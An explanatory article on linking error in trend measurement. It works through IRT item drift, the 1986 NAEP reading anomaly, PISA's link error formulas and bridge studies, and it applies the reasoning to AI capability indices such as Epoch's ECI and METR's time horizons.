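# Linking error and uncertainty in long-run trends of AI capability

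## What is linking error, and why does a long-run trend need it?

Linking error is the part of the uncertainty in a trend that comes from joining one test to another. When a test changes over time, researchers have to put the old and new results on one scale, and the outcome depends partly on which shared questions, tasks or benchmarks they use to do it. The idea comes from school surveys, which track children's attainment over decades while replacing parts of the test. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, publishes a "link error" with its trends. Long-run trends of AI capability also join different tests, and these change faster because AI models often master a test within a few years of its release and researchers then write a harder one.

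Tests mostly change for mundane reasons. In its early years, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main survey of what American schoolchildren know, published some of its questions after each round. Published questions could not be reused, and the shrinking stock of old unpublished ones became a major reason to redesign the survey in the early 1980s (Haertel 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Content also becomes outdated. The 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds, for example, included slide rule computation. An AI benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) usually stops being useful when every new model scores close to 100%, because the scores no longer distinguish between models.

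Linking means putting results from different tests, or different versions of a test, on one scale. The usual method is to keep some questions in both versions. These shared questions, called link items, tie the two scales together if there are enough of them and they still measure what they used to. Both requirements are among the conditions that the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs PISA, sets for its own trends.

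### Why two tests have no common zero

Large surveys do their linking with item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict success on a question from the test-taker's ability and from the question's difficulty and slope. The standard logistic form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is its slope, meaning how steeply the chance of success climbs as ability rises. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one unit below it a 27% chance.

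Only the difference θ − *b* enters the formula. Add 3 to every ability and 3 to every difficulty, and each prediction stays exactly as it was. So a single test can establish how far apart two test-takers are, but the zero of its scale is arbitrary. Suppose that one group takes a test this year and a different group takes another test next year, with no question in common. The two zeros then have nothing to do with each other, and "ability rose by 0.2" has no meaning until somebody lines them up. (The size of the unit is arbitrary too. The example below sets every slope to 1 to keep that complication out.)

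### One question drifts, and everyone's score moves

Suppose two tests, given a year apart, share five questions, and the students in both years are equally able. Analysts fit the IRT model to each year separately and set that year's average student at zero. Four of the shared questions have the same difficulty in both years. The other, question D, has become one unit easier for a reason unrelated to ability, perhaps because a popular television programme explained the answer.

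| Shared question | Difficulty, year 1 | Difficulty, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

To link the years, the analysts assume that the shared questions are, on average, equally hard in both years. The average estimated difficulty of these questions is 0.2 lower in the second year, so the analysts raise the whole second-year scale by 0.2. This also raises the average second-year student to 0.2, and the published trend shows an improvement that never happened. If the survey reports 100 points per unit, the false gain is 20 points.

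Every student gets those 20 points, including the ones who answered D wrongly, so comparisons between two students or two countries in the same year are unaffected. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, a study of an international reading survey, also says that linking error matters only for comparisons across rounds of a survey. PISA likewise treats the error as one shift of the whole scale, and OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* applies the same link error to a score of 400 as to one of 600.

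What happened to D is called item drift, a change over time in how hard one item is relative to the others. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, gives a real example, a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science.

### Why more test-takers do not help

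The usual error bars on a survey would not have shown the problem with question D, because they cover only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample of people instead of everyone. For an AI model, the equivalent uncertainty comes from running a finite number of attempts. Statisticians express sampling error as a standard error, which is roughly how much the result would typically vary if they repeated the survey many times with fresh samples. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If its assumptions hold, a method that produces such intervals should capture the true value about 95 times in 100.

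Suppose 10,000 students took each test and their abilities have a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the imprecision of each student's score, the standard error of a year's average is 1 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01, and the standard error of the difference between two years is about 0.014. The 95% interval for the trend then runs from 0.17 to 0.23, well above the true change of zero. With a million students in each year, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on 0.20.

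Leaving out one question at a time gives a better clue to the uncertainty. The trend is exactly zero without question D and 0.25 without any one of the other four. An estimate that depends this much on the choice of link items needs a wide margin of error. The bootstrap is a general way to work out how wide. The analyst redraws the data at random with replacement, so that some pieces appear more than once and others drop out, then repeats the whole calculation. After perhaps a thousand such rounds, the spread of the results estimates the standard error. The method needs no special formula, so it suits complicated calculations.

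It does need a decision about what to redraw. A bootstrap that redraws students leaves question D in place every time, and so reproduces the tiny standard error of 0.014. Redrawing the five shared questions gives something else entirely. In about a third of the redraws D is absent and the trend is zero. In 41% it appears once and the trend is 0.2, and in the remaining quarter or so it appears at least twice, for a trend of 0.4 or more. The standard error comes to about 0.18. Combining the two sources gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.55, which is honest about how little five questions can establish. (Five is too few for a trustworthy bootstrap, but the order of magnitude is right.)

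Linking error can be reduced by using more link items, or items whose difficulty changes less between rounds. Surveys therefore reuse many items. For example, the 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science, had 126 eighth-grade mathematics items in common.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Question D is invented, but NAEP had a much larger version of the same problem. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a testing company, took over the survey in 1983. It introduced IRT scales and a new design in which blocks of questions appeared in many different combinations and orders. The first round under this design, in 1984, was added to the trend without a scandal, but the second round caused one.

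When ETS compiled the 1986 reading results, the scores of 17-year-olds had dropped steeply since 1984, by about two years' worth of normal growth. Scores had also fallen substantially for 9-year-olds but, oddly, had risen slightly for 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found the drop "unbelievable" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Scores in the other subjects looked normal. NAEP asked test publishers and state officials, who had seen no such decline in their own results. It held back its trend report while staff checked the sampling and the statistical procedures, and even considered whether the Challenger explosion had affected pupils who sat the test that day, but none of these explained the drop.

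The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. The panel found that the 1986 test had taken place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had included more background questions for pupils. It concluded that changes in design and administration had most likely lowered the scores of weaker pupils, and that the 1984 results may have been unusually high. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that one member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast. His argument was sensible but rested only on plausibility, and the 1984 and 1986 data could not settle the question. Different pupils had taken different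 tests in different years, so a change in the pupils would look the same as a change in the test.

In 1988, NAEP ran a follow-up experiment that separated the two. It gave the 1984 test to one sample of pupils and the 1986 test to a comparable sample, a design that survey designers call a bridge study. Because the samples are comparable and tested at the same time, any gap between their results beyond chance must come from the test.

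Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. The large declines probably arose because the 1986 test had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. According to Rothman's (1990) summary of the findings in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, average reading proficiency had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. For 13-year-olds, the correction turned a small rise into a small fall. But the report called the results "not fully understood", NAEP still declined to publish the 1986 scores, and Zwick (1992) later attributed the apparent drop only "in part" to changes of this kind.

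The link items in 1986 had the same wording as in 1984, but their place in the booklet and the questions around them were different, and that apparently changed how hard they were. The 1986 assessment was the largest that NAEP had ever conducted, but its sample size did not protect against this error. A bootstrap over questions would have given only some protection. It detects when some link items shift in difficulty more than others, as with question D, but not when a new layout makes all of them harder by the same amount. Detecting that kind of shift takes a bridge study or some other outside check.

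The 1990 report closed with advice that testing specialists still repeat: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP acted on it by running a separate long-term trend assessment, with the same booklets and procedures in each round, while its main assessment could still change with the curriculum. Keeping the questions the same doesn't fully solve the problem, because the world around them can still change, as the acid rain question shows.

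### Two AI trends built on changing tests

Nobody can follow that advice for long with AI. Nearly every model from a few years ago would have scored zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, and the older tests are now too easy. Two of the most widely used long-run measures handle this problem differently.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a stitched index, which means it is one capability scale built from many benchmarks that were given to overlapping sets of models. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and infers how hard each one is from the models that took several of them, so a model earns a higher ECI score for doing well on harder benchmarks. The zero and the unit are again arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The mix of benchmarks changes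 over time. Early and late models have mostly taken different tests, so the comparison between them depends on the benchmarks and models that overlap in the middle. A benchmark whose problems leaked into the training data of newer models would behave just like question D.

The other measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. It is the time people take to complete tasks on which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on the tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve, much like the IRT curve above but with human working time in place of difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,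 and they have changed since METR published the first version of the measure in March 2025. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, uses a larger set, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts as about 230 tasks from about 80 families of related tasks. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, as the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes, so the tasks and the test conditions changed at the same time. More changes are likely, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even the larger set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

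## How do PISA and NAEP calculate and report linking error?

PISA publishes a link error in score points for each subject and each earlier round, and includes it in the uncertainty of the changes it reports. For reading between 2015 and 2018, it was 3.93 points. PISA has calculated link error in three ways, and the current method differs from the first two more than readers might expect from the shared name. NAEP, TIMSS and PIRLS link their rounds differently.

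PISA tests reading, mathematics and science, usually every three years, and one subject takes up most of the testing time in each round. Its scales originally had a standard deviation of about 100 points among students in OECD countries. To place students on these scales, analysts first fit the IRT model to students' answers to estimate the difficulty of each question, a step called calibration.

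### The spread of shifts across link items

The earliest method compares two calibrations, one from each round, and looks at how much the difficulty of each link item has shifted. If every item has shifted by the same amount, the link items agree perfectly about how to line up the scales. The more they disagree, the more the answer depends on which of them happened to be in the test. The formula is

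$$\text{link error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{L}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(d_i - \bar{d}\right)^2$$

where *L* is the number of link items, *dᵢ* is the new difficulty of item *i* minus its old difficulty, *d̄* is the average of these shifts and *s* is their standard deviation.

This is the usual formula for the standard error of an average, applied to questions instead of people. It treats the link items as a random sample from a large pool of questions that PISA could have used. Link items aren't actually chosen at random, but the assumption gives a usable estimate of how different the trend might have been with other items.

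The invented example with question D shows the formula at work. Its five shifts were 0, 0, 0, −1 and 0, so their standard deviation is 0.45 and the link error is 0.20. On a scale with 100 points per unit, that is 20 points, exactly the size of the false gain. An analyst who used this formula would have seen that the gain was no bigger than its own standard error. (The bootstrap gave 0.18. The formula divides by *L* − 1 where the bootstrap in effect divides by *L*, which matters with only five items.)

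### Questions that share a text

The assumption of a random sample has a more practical weakness, because PISA's questions mostly come in units, each made up of a text, graph or table and several questions about it. If a topic becomes more familiar, as acid rain did, all the questions in its unit may become easier together. In that case, 20 link items in five units provide much less information than 20 unrelated ones.

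From 2006, PISA therefore calculated the spread between units:

$$\text{link error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j^2\,\bar{c}_j^{\,2}}{K(K-1)\,\bar{m}^2}}$$

Here *K* is the number of units, *mⱼ* is the number of link items in unit *j*, *m̄* is the average number of link items per unit, and *c̄ⱼ* is the average shift of the items in unit *j* minus the average shift of all link items. The formula gives more weight to units with more items. If all units are the same size, it reduces to the earlier formula, with units in place of items.

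Suppose a test has five units of four questions, and all the questions in a unit shift by the same amount, with shifts of 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3 for the five units. The first formula treats the 20 questions as independent and gives a link error of 0.046, or 4.6 points on the same scale as before. The second gives 0.10, or 10 points, so ignoring the units would understate the error by more than half. If the questions shifted independently of the others in their unit, the two formulas would usually give similar answers. The same reasoning applies to any test with related groups of tasks, such as METR's task families.

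### Comparing country means since 2015

In 2015 PISA moved most testing from paper to computers, adopted a more flexible scaling model, and began treating unanswered questions at the end of a test as if they had not been part of the test, instead of counting them as wrong. The OECD decided to account for the uncertainty from these changes when testing whether trends were significant, rather than recalculate its old results with the new methods. It restated this policy in its annex on PISA 2022.

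A formula for shifts in item difficulty cannot fully cover changes of this kind, so PISA introduced a new method. To estimate the link error between 2009 and 2018, for example, analysts use students' 2009 answers to recalculate each country's average under the new calibration, then subtract the average that PISA originally reported. Both averages come from the same answers, so a difference between them reflects the scaling and not a change in what students know.

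The link error is the spread of these differences across countries:

$$\text{link error} = S_n(\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_G), \qquad \delta_g = \bar{y}_g^{\text{ rescaled}} - \bar{y}_g^{\text{ original}}$$

where *G* is the number of countries with results in both rounds, the two *ȳ* terms are country *g*'s rescaled and original averages for the earlier round, and *Sₙ* is a robust substitute for the standard deviation. PISA uses a robust measure because it has few data points, and a single odd country could otherwise dominate the result. The definition is

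$$S_n = 1.1926 \times \operatorname{median}_g\left(\operatorname{median}_h\,|\delta_g - \delta_h|\right)$$

Each country has a median distance between its difference and the other countries' differences. The result is the median of these medians, multiplied by 1.1926 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

Suppose five countries have differences of −3, −1, 0, 2 and 4 points. Ignoring a correction for small samples, *Sₙ* is 2.4 and the ordinary standard deviation is 2.7. If the 4 were instead 40, perhaps because of a serious problem in one country, the standard deviation would rise to 18.2, but *Sₙ* would rise only to 3.6.

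The new method also measures disagreement among countries, without dividing it by anything, whereas the old formulas measured disagreement among items and divided it by the square root of the number of items or units. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) compares the two approaches and treats them as capturing different aspects of uncertainty, so link errors from 2012 and 2018 aren't directly comparable.

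### What the link error does to a change

Whichever method produces the link error, PISA uses it in the same way. The standard error of a change between an earlier round *t* and 2018 is

$$\sigma(\Delta_{2018-t}) = \sqrt{\sigma_{2018}^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \text{link error}_{2018,t}^2}$$

The first two terms are the squared standard errors of the country's average in each round. These errors come mainly from the sampling of students and schools, and to a lesser extent from the imprecision of the test. The formula adds squares because it assumes that the three errors are independent. The largest error therefore tends to dominate the total, and reducing the smaller ones lowers it only slightly.

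Suppose a country's average reading score rose by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, with a sampling error of 2.5 points in each year. Without the link error, the standard error of the change is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. The gain is 2.3 times its standard error, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. Adding the link error of 3.93 points raises the standard error to 5.3. The gain is then only 1.5 times its standard error, so it is no longer significant, and the interval runs from about −2 to 18 points.

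Testing more students would not make this result significant. With four times as many, the sampling error in each year might fall to 1.25 points, but the standard error of the change would still be 4.3 points, and a gain would have to exceed 8.4 points to be significant. Even if the country had tested all its 15-year-olds in both years, the gain would still have to exceed about 7.7 points.

The effect depends heavily on which two rounds are compared. The table below assumes a sampling error of 2.5 points in each year and uses three link errors from PISA 2018.

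| Comparison with 2018 | Link error | Standard error of the change | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link error | 0 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Science since 2015 | 1.51 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Reading since 2015 | 3.93 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Reading since 2003 | 7.77 | 8.5 | 16.7 |

OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around age 15 typically gain about 20 points in a year. It warns against converting score differences mechanically into years of schooling, because the pace differs so much between countries. As a rough comparison, though, a country's reading average could have changed by well over half a year's typical progress between 2003 and 2018 without the change being distinguishable from noise in PISA's results.

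### The errors published with PISA 2018

The full set of link errors that the OECD published with the 2018 results looks like this, in score points:

| Earlier round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

The gaps exist because PISA compares results in a subject only as far back as the first round in which that subject took up most of the test. That round was 2003 for mathematics and 2006 for science.

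Linking error depends on how well two particular calibrations agree, and the number of years between rounds is at best a rough guide to its size. In reading, the link from 2018 back to 2003 is nearly twice as uncertain as the link back to 2000. In mathematics, the link from 2018 to 2003 has a smaller error than the links to 2006, 2009 or 2012.

The linking errors in mathematics and science are smallest for 2015, as expected, since PISA had by then switched to computers and the new scaling model. In reading, however, the error is larger for 2015 than for 2009. This may be because reading was the main subject in 2018 and PISA had revised the reading framework, the document that defines what the test should cover, but the table alone is not enough to confirm this.

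### Why every country gets the same error

PISA applies each figure in the table to every country because it treats the link as one shift of the whole scale. If that shift is off by 3 points, it is off by 3 points for every country. Sampling errors, by contrast, are separate for each country. If Finland's sample happens to be a little too strong, that doesn't affect Mexico's.

The distinction becomes important when somebody averages over countries. Write *G* for the number of countries, and suppose they all have the same sampling errors. The standard error of their average change is then

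$$\sigma(\bar{\Delta}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{G} + \text{link error}^2}$$

Only the first term shrinks as *G* grows. With 35 countries and a sampling error of 2.5 points in each year, the sampling part of the error falls from 3.5 points for a single country to 0.6 for the average. The link error in reading between 2015 and 2018 stays at 3.93, so the total error for the average is 3.98. The average would have to change by 7.8 points for the change to be statistically significant, compared with 10.4 for a single country. Omitting the link error would wrongly lower the threshold for the average to 1.2 points.

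A trend in the same direction in many countries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If scores fall in 40 countries, a single linking error could have lowered them all, so the declines are not 40 independent confirmations.

### What the PISA 2025 results imply

The PISA 2025 results came out on September 8, 2026, according to *Measuring Up* (2026), the report on Canada's results from its council of education ministers (CMEC). More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part. OECD's *Reader's guide* lists the technical report as forthcoming, but the published results give some indication of the size of the link errors since 2022.

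Across 35 OECD countries, average scores fell by 14 points in reading, 9 in mathematics and 3 in science between 2022 and 2025. The OECD counts the first two changes as significant but not the third. If the sampling errors were again around 2.5 points per country, the 3-point fall in science would be five times its sampling error, which would make it highly significant without link error. Since the OECD does not count it as significant, this suggests that the link error in science is at least 1.1 points, even allowing for rounding, and probably larger.

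The country results give a second clue. Of the 74 countries and economies that can compare both rounds in all three subjects, 42 had a significant decline in reading and 38 in mathematics. As it happens, exactly 42 fell by 8 points or more in reading, and exactly 38 fell by 9 or more in mathematics. So the bar for significance seems to lie at about 8 points in reading and 9 in mathematics. With typical sampling errors, that would fit link errors of very roughly 1.5 and 2.5 points. (This is only a rough inference. Sampling errors vary a lot between countries, so the match between the two counts may be partly luck.)

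Those would be modest errors by PISA's standards, but they could still shift many countries' results at once. If the link had made every 2025 mathematics average 4 points too low, which is less than twice the link error, correcting it would reduce the number of countries with a fall of 9 points or more from 38 to 14. The same correction would affect the reading results less, with 37 of the 42 countries still down by at least 8 points.

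### Comparisons in which the link error cancels

As with question D, a shift of the whole scale does not change gaps within a year, whether between two countries, between boys and girls, or between strong and weak students. It therefore does not affect changes in these gaps over time either. PISA leaves the link error out of the standard errors for all these results, and for correlations and regression coefficients within a round.

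For example, between 2022 and 2025, average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 20 points among advantaged students and by 4 points among disadvantaged ones. Both declines contain the link error. The 16-point narrowing of the gap does not, because any misplacement of the scale affects both groups equally. In science, the OECD treats a 3-point fall in the average as no significant change, yet reports that the gap between the highest- and lowest-achieving students widened by about 3 points. A change of that size can be large enough to establish for a gap even when it is too small to establish for an average.

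The cancellation is exact only if the link shifts the scale without stretching it. PISA's link error covers the position of the scale but not the size of its unit. Both can depend on which items a test contains, and *Linking Error in the 2PL Model* (Robitzsch, 2023) defines linking errors as variability in means or standard deviations that comes from the choice of items. If a new calibration stretched the scale by 2%, a 250-point gap would appear to grow by 5 points, and PISA's published link error would not account for the change.

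### Percentages and longer trends

Some results are not averages on the PISA scale, so the OECD cannot put the link error directly into the formula. One example is the share of students below Level 2, which PISA regards as the baseline of proficiency. If the whole scale moves by 4 points, this share changes by the proportion of students whose scores cross the cut-off.

PISA uses simulation to estimate the link error for the percentage of students who score below a cut-off. It draws 500 random errors from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the link error for scores. It then adds each error to the students' 2018 scores and recalculates the percentage. The standard deviation of the 500 percentages is the estimate.

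The link error for a percentage depends on how many students score near the cut-off. In a country with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 100, about 0.24% of students fall at each score point near a cut-off 100 points below the average, so a link error of 3.93 points amounts to about one percentage point. Far fewer students score near a cut-off 200 points below the average, so the same link error amounts to 0.2 percentage points there. So link errors for percentages, unlike those for averages, differ between countries, and even between boys and girls in the same country.

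Trends over more than two rounds need another adjustment. PISA fits a straight line to a country's results and reports its slope as the average change per three-year period. The standard error of the slope again combines a sampling part, which is specific to the country, with a link part that all countries with results from the same rounds have in common:

$$\sigma(\beta_1) = \sqrt{\sigma_{s,i}^2(\beta_1) + \sigma_l^2(\beta_1)}$$

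where *β₁* is the slope, *σₛ,ᵢ* is the sampling part for country *i* and *σₗ* is the link part.

With three equally spaced rounds, the link part can be calculated by hand. The slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference between the last result and the first, regardless of the middle result. For reading in 2012, 2015 and 2018, the link part is therefore half the 2012–2018 link error of 3.74 points, or 1.87 points per three-year period. With four rounds, the slope depends on three link errors, so the correlations between them matter. PISA draws 2,000 sets of link errors from a distribution that includes these correlations. It calculates the slope each set would produce if only the scales had changed, and the spread of these slopes gives the link part.

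The OECD calls the average trend a more robust measure than a comparison of two rounds because one abnormal result affects it less. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the smaller link error per period can mislead. In the three-round example, 1.87 points per period over two periods is 3.74 points in total, the same error as before spread over a longer time. A steep trend over many rounds can easily exceed that error, but a slow one may not.

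### Calibrating two rounds together in TIMSS and PIRLS

The international surveys TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) use concurrent calibration. Analysts pool the answers from the previous and current rounds and fit a single model to both. Each item kept as a link gets one difficulty for both rounds. The analysts then apply a linear transformation to the new scale so that the students from the previous round have the same average and standard deviation as in the original report. The same transformation puts the new students on the old scale.

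This procedure gives each item a single difficulty, so it hides the shifts in difficulty that PISA's early formulas relied on. The shifts still affect the trend, because the model fits that one difficulty to data from all the rounds. If question D has become easier for some reason unrelated to ability, the new students will do better on it than the model predicts, and part of that difference will raise their scores.

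TIMSS and PIRLS do not publish a table of link errors like PISA's, so estimates for them have to come from separate research. One general approach is to leave out one link item, or one group of related items, then repeat the whole calibration and see how far the trend moves. After doing this for each of the *K* items or groups, the analyst combines the results with the formula known as the jackknife:

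$$\text{link error} = \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(T_{(-k)} - \bar{T}\right)^2}$$

where *T₍₋ₖ₎* is the trend without group *k* and *T̄* is the average of these trends. For the example with question D, the jackknife turns the five leave-one-out trends (one of zero and four of 0.25) into a link error of 0.20, the same answer as PISA's first formula. It never needs separate difficulties for the two rounds, which is why it works with concurrent calibration.

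For PIRLS it makes sense to leave out whole reading passages along with their questions, for the same reason that PISA calculates its errors by unit. A reading test has room for only a limited number of passages. Even if dozens of questions carry over, they may belong to just a handful of texts, and the small number of texts limits the precision of the link.

Countries sometimes put questions from these surveys into their national tests to report national results on an international scale. Hastedt and Desa (2015), in *Linking Errors Between Two Populations and Tests*, used simulations to study the resulting errors. Such a link must account for more differences than one between two rounds of TIMSS, because the tests it joins differ in more than a few replaced questions.

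### NAEP's move to tablets

NAEP ordinarily links its rounds much as TIMSS does, by calibrating adjacent rounds together. In 2017, however, its main reading and mathematics assessments for grades 4 and 8 moved from paper to tablets. A question may be harder or easier on a screen than on paper, so NAEP could no longer rely on its old difficulty to link the rounds. NAEP had reason to be careful after the 1986 reading anomaly. It ran another bridge study, giving the paper version to some pupils and the digital version to others in the same year.

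Because the two groups are comparable, the link does not have to assume that the questions have kept their difficulty. In its simplest form, it moves and stretches the digital scores until they have the same average and spread as the paper scores:

$$x^{*} = \mu_P + \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}\,(x - \mu_D)$$

where *x* is a score on the digital scale, *x\** is the same score on the old paper scale, *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of each group, and *P* and *D* stand for paper and digital.

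The error in this kind of link comes from chance differences between the two groups. For a pupil of average ability, it is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the paper average had a standard error of 0.5 points and the digital average one of 0.3, the link error would be about 0.6 points. Testing more pupils reduces this error, unlike the error that comes from link items. Four times as many pupils in both groups would halve it.

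The formula sets the average digital score equal to the average paper score, so in this simple version the national change from 2015 to 2017 depends entirely on the pupils who took the paper test in 2017. The digital group adds no precision to that comparison, even though it may be much larger. It is useful for comparing states and groups of pupils within 2017, where the link error cancels, as it does in PISA.

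So there is no reason to expect NAEP to have a figure that means the same thing as PISA's 3.93. Anyone comparing a NAEP change across 2017 with a PISA change should first check the technical documentation of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which is responsible for NAEP, to see whether the standard error of the NAEP change includes the error from the bridge. If it doesn't, the NAEP change will look more certain than it is.

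Even a standard error that includes the bridge may cover only the sampling of pupils. The move to a screen probably hurts performance on some questions more than others, such as those that involve long texts or drawing a graph, so a test with a different mix of questions would have needed a different adjustment. To estimate that part of the uncertainty, analysts would have to vary the questions as well as the pupils.

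## What do published linking errors in education leave out?

PISA's link error covers only part of the uncertainty in a trend, and the part it covers changed in 2015. In *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke conclude that the current figure does not generalise the old one. According to Robitzsch, the current figure reflects how much PISA assumes its items' properties changed between two rounds, not how much the trend depends on the choice of link items.

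Two invented cases show how the formulas can give different results. In the first, some link items become easier by the same amount in every country, and the new calibration moves each country's earlier average by exactly 5 points. The old formula gives a sizeable error because the items imply different alignments of the scales. The current formula gives zero because it measures how much the change in average varies across countries. In the second case, each item becomes easier in some countries and harder in others, and these shifts cancel out internationally. The old formula then gives zero, but the current one can give an error above zero because the shifts differ between countries.

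PISA applies its link error as if it described a single shift of the whole scale, but the current formula cannot detect a shift that is the same for every country. The published figures are well above zero because real recalibrations never move every country equally, so they are at best an indirect guide to the size of a common shift.

### A fixed set of questions or a sample?

Some analysts would say that link items need no linking error. If the five shared questions in the example with question D are the only ones of interest, the trend on them is 0.2. Anyone who repeated the survey would use the same five, so only the students would vary, and sampling error would account for all the uncertainty. A linking error arises only if the five questions stand for a larger set that the survey could have used, because a different five would then have given a different trend.

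Robitzsch notes that most studies that link tests report no linking error, and suggests two reasons. Simulation studies usually assume the IRT model fits perfectly, which rules out item drift. Other analysts accept that the model doesn't fit perfectly but treat the items as fixed, so their margins of error don't include the misfit.

A reviewer of Robitzsch's paper objected that the formulas assume link items are a representative sample from a population of items, which is not true of real link items. Robitzsch replied that the infinite pool of items is only a device for justifying the statistics, and that the linking error still describes how much the result depends on items that behave differently in different groups. On this view, surveys should almost always report the linking error, although drift does not generally invalidate a trend.

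Whether a survey needs a linking error depends on what it claims to measure. PISA reports trends in reading, which is much broader than performance on a particular set of questions. The OECD also requires the items to cover the aspects of the framework adequately, which makes sense only if the items represent something larger. So PISA needs a linking error, even if its exact size is uncertain because the calculation assumes random sampling of items.

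A middle position treats the link items as a random sample from a limited pool of *N* questions. Standard sampling theory then multiplies the linking error by √(1 − *L*/*N*), where *L* is the number of link items. With 34 link items, this factor is 0.98 for a pool of 1,000, which barely changes the error, and 0.39 for a pool of 40. If the link items are the whole pool, the factor is zero, as in the fixed view.

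The usual estimates can also be too large. *Linking Error Estimation in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration* (Robitzsch, 2025) shows that the jackknife counts some sampling error as linking error. Leaving out an item changes the result partly because the item really behaves differently and partly because a limited number of students answered it. Suppose the shifts of 25 link items have a standard deviation of 0.25, but chance differences between the students alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.15. The real shifts then have a standard deviation of √(0.25² − 0.15²), or 0.20, and the linking error falls from 5 points to 4 on a scale with 100 points per unit. The correction matters most when few people have answered each item. *Linking Error Estimation in Stocking–Lord Linking* (Robitzsch, 2024) reports simulations of another linking method, in which intervals with a corrected linking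 error captured the true value more reliably than intervals with sampling error alone.

### Questions that are harder in some countries

A question can be unusually easy in one country, perhaps because its curriculum covers the topic early or because the translation contains a hint. Until 2015, PISA's link error ignored such differences. Even if they stay constant, they can distort a trend when the mix of questions changes. When a subject goes from the main one to a minor one, PISA drops many of its questions, and a country that did unusually well on the dropped questions will appear to decline.

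Robitzsch separates the sources of error. If all items have the same slope, the squared linking error for one country's trend is

$$\text{LE}^2 = \frac{2\tau_{d}^2}{L} + \tau_{c}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} - \frac{2L}{n_1 n_2}\right) + \tau_{cd}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the total numbers of items in the two rounds and *L* is the number of link items. Each *τ* is a standard deviation of item difficulties. The first, *τ_d*, describes drift that all countries share, which is the part that PISA's first formula covered. The second, *τ_c*, describes lasting differences between a country and the rest of the world, and *τ_cd* describes differences specific to one country in one round. If both rounds use exactly the same items, the middle term is zero.

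PISA science had 103 items in 2006 and 53 in 2009, with 52 in common. Suppose that *τ_c* is 0.3, which Robitzsch considers about average for PISA, and that the other two are 0.15. On a scale with 100 points per unit, shared drift then contributes an error of 2.9 points, lasting country differences another 2.9 and country-specific drift 2.5. Together they make 4.9 points. A link error based on shared drift alone would therefore be 40% too small. (The example treats the items as independent. Questions that share a text would make all three parts larger.)

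The effect on published findings can be large. Robitzsch and Lüdtke had already derived this kind of formula in 2019 and applied it to the change in PISA reading scores between 2006 and 2009. The change was significant in 13 countries with the official standard errors but in only 5 with theirs.

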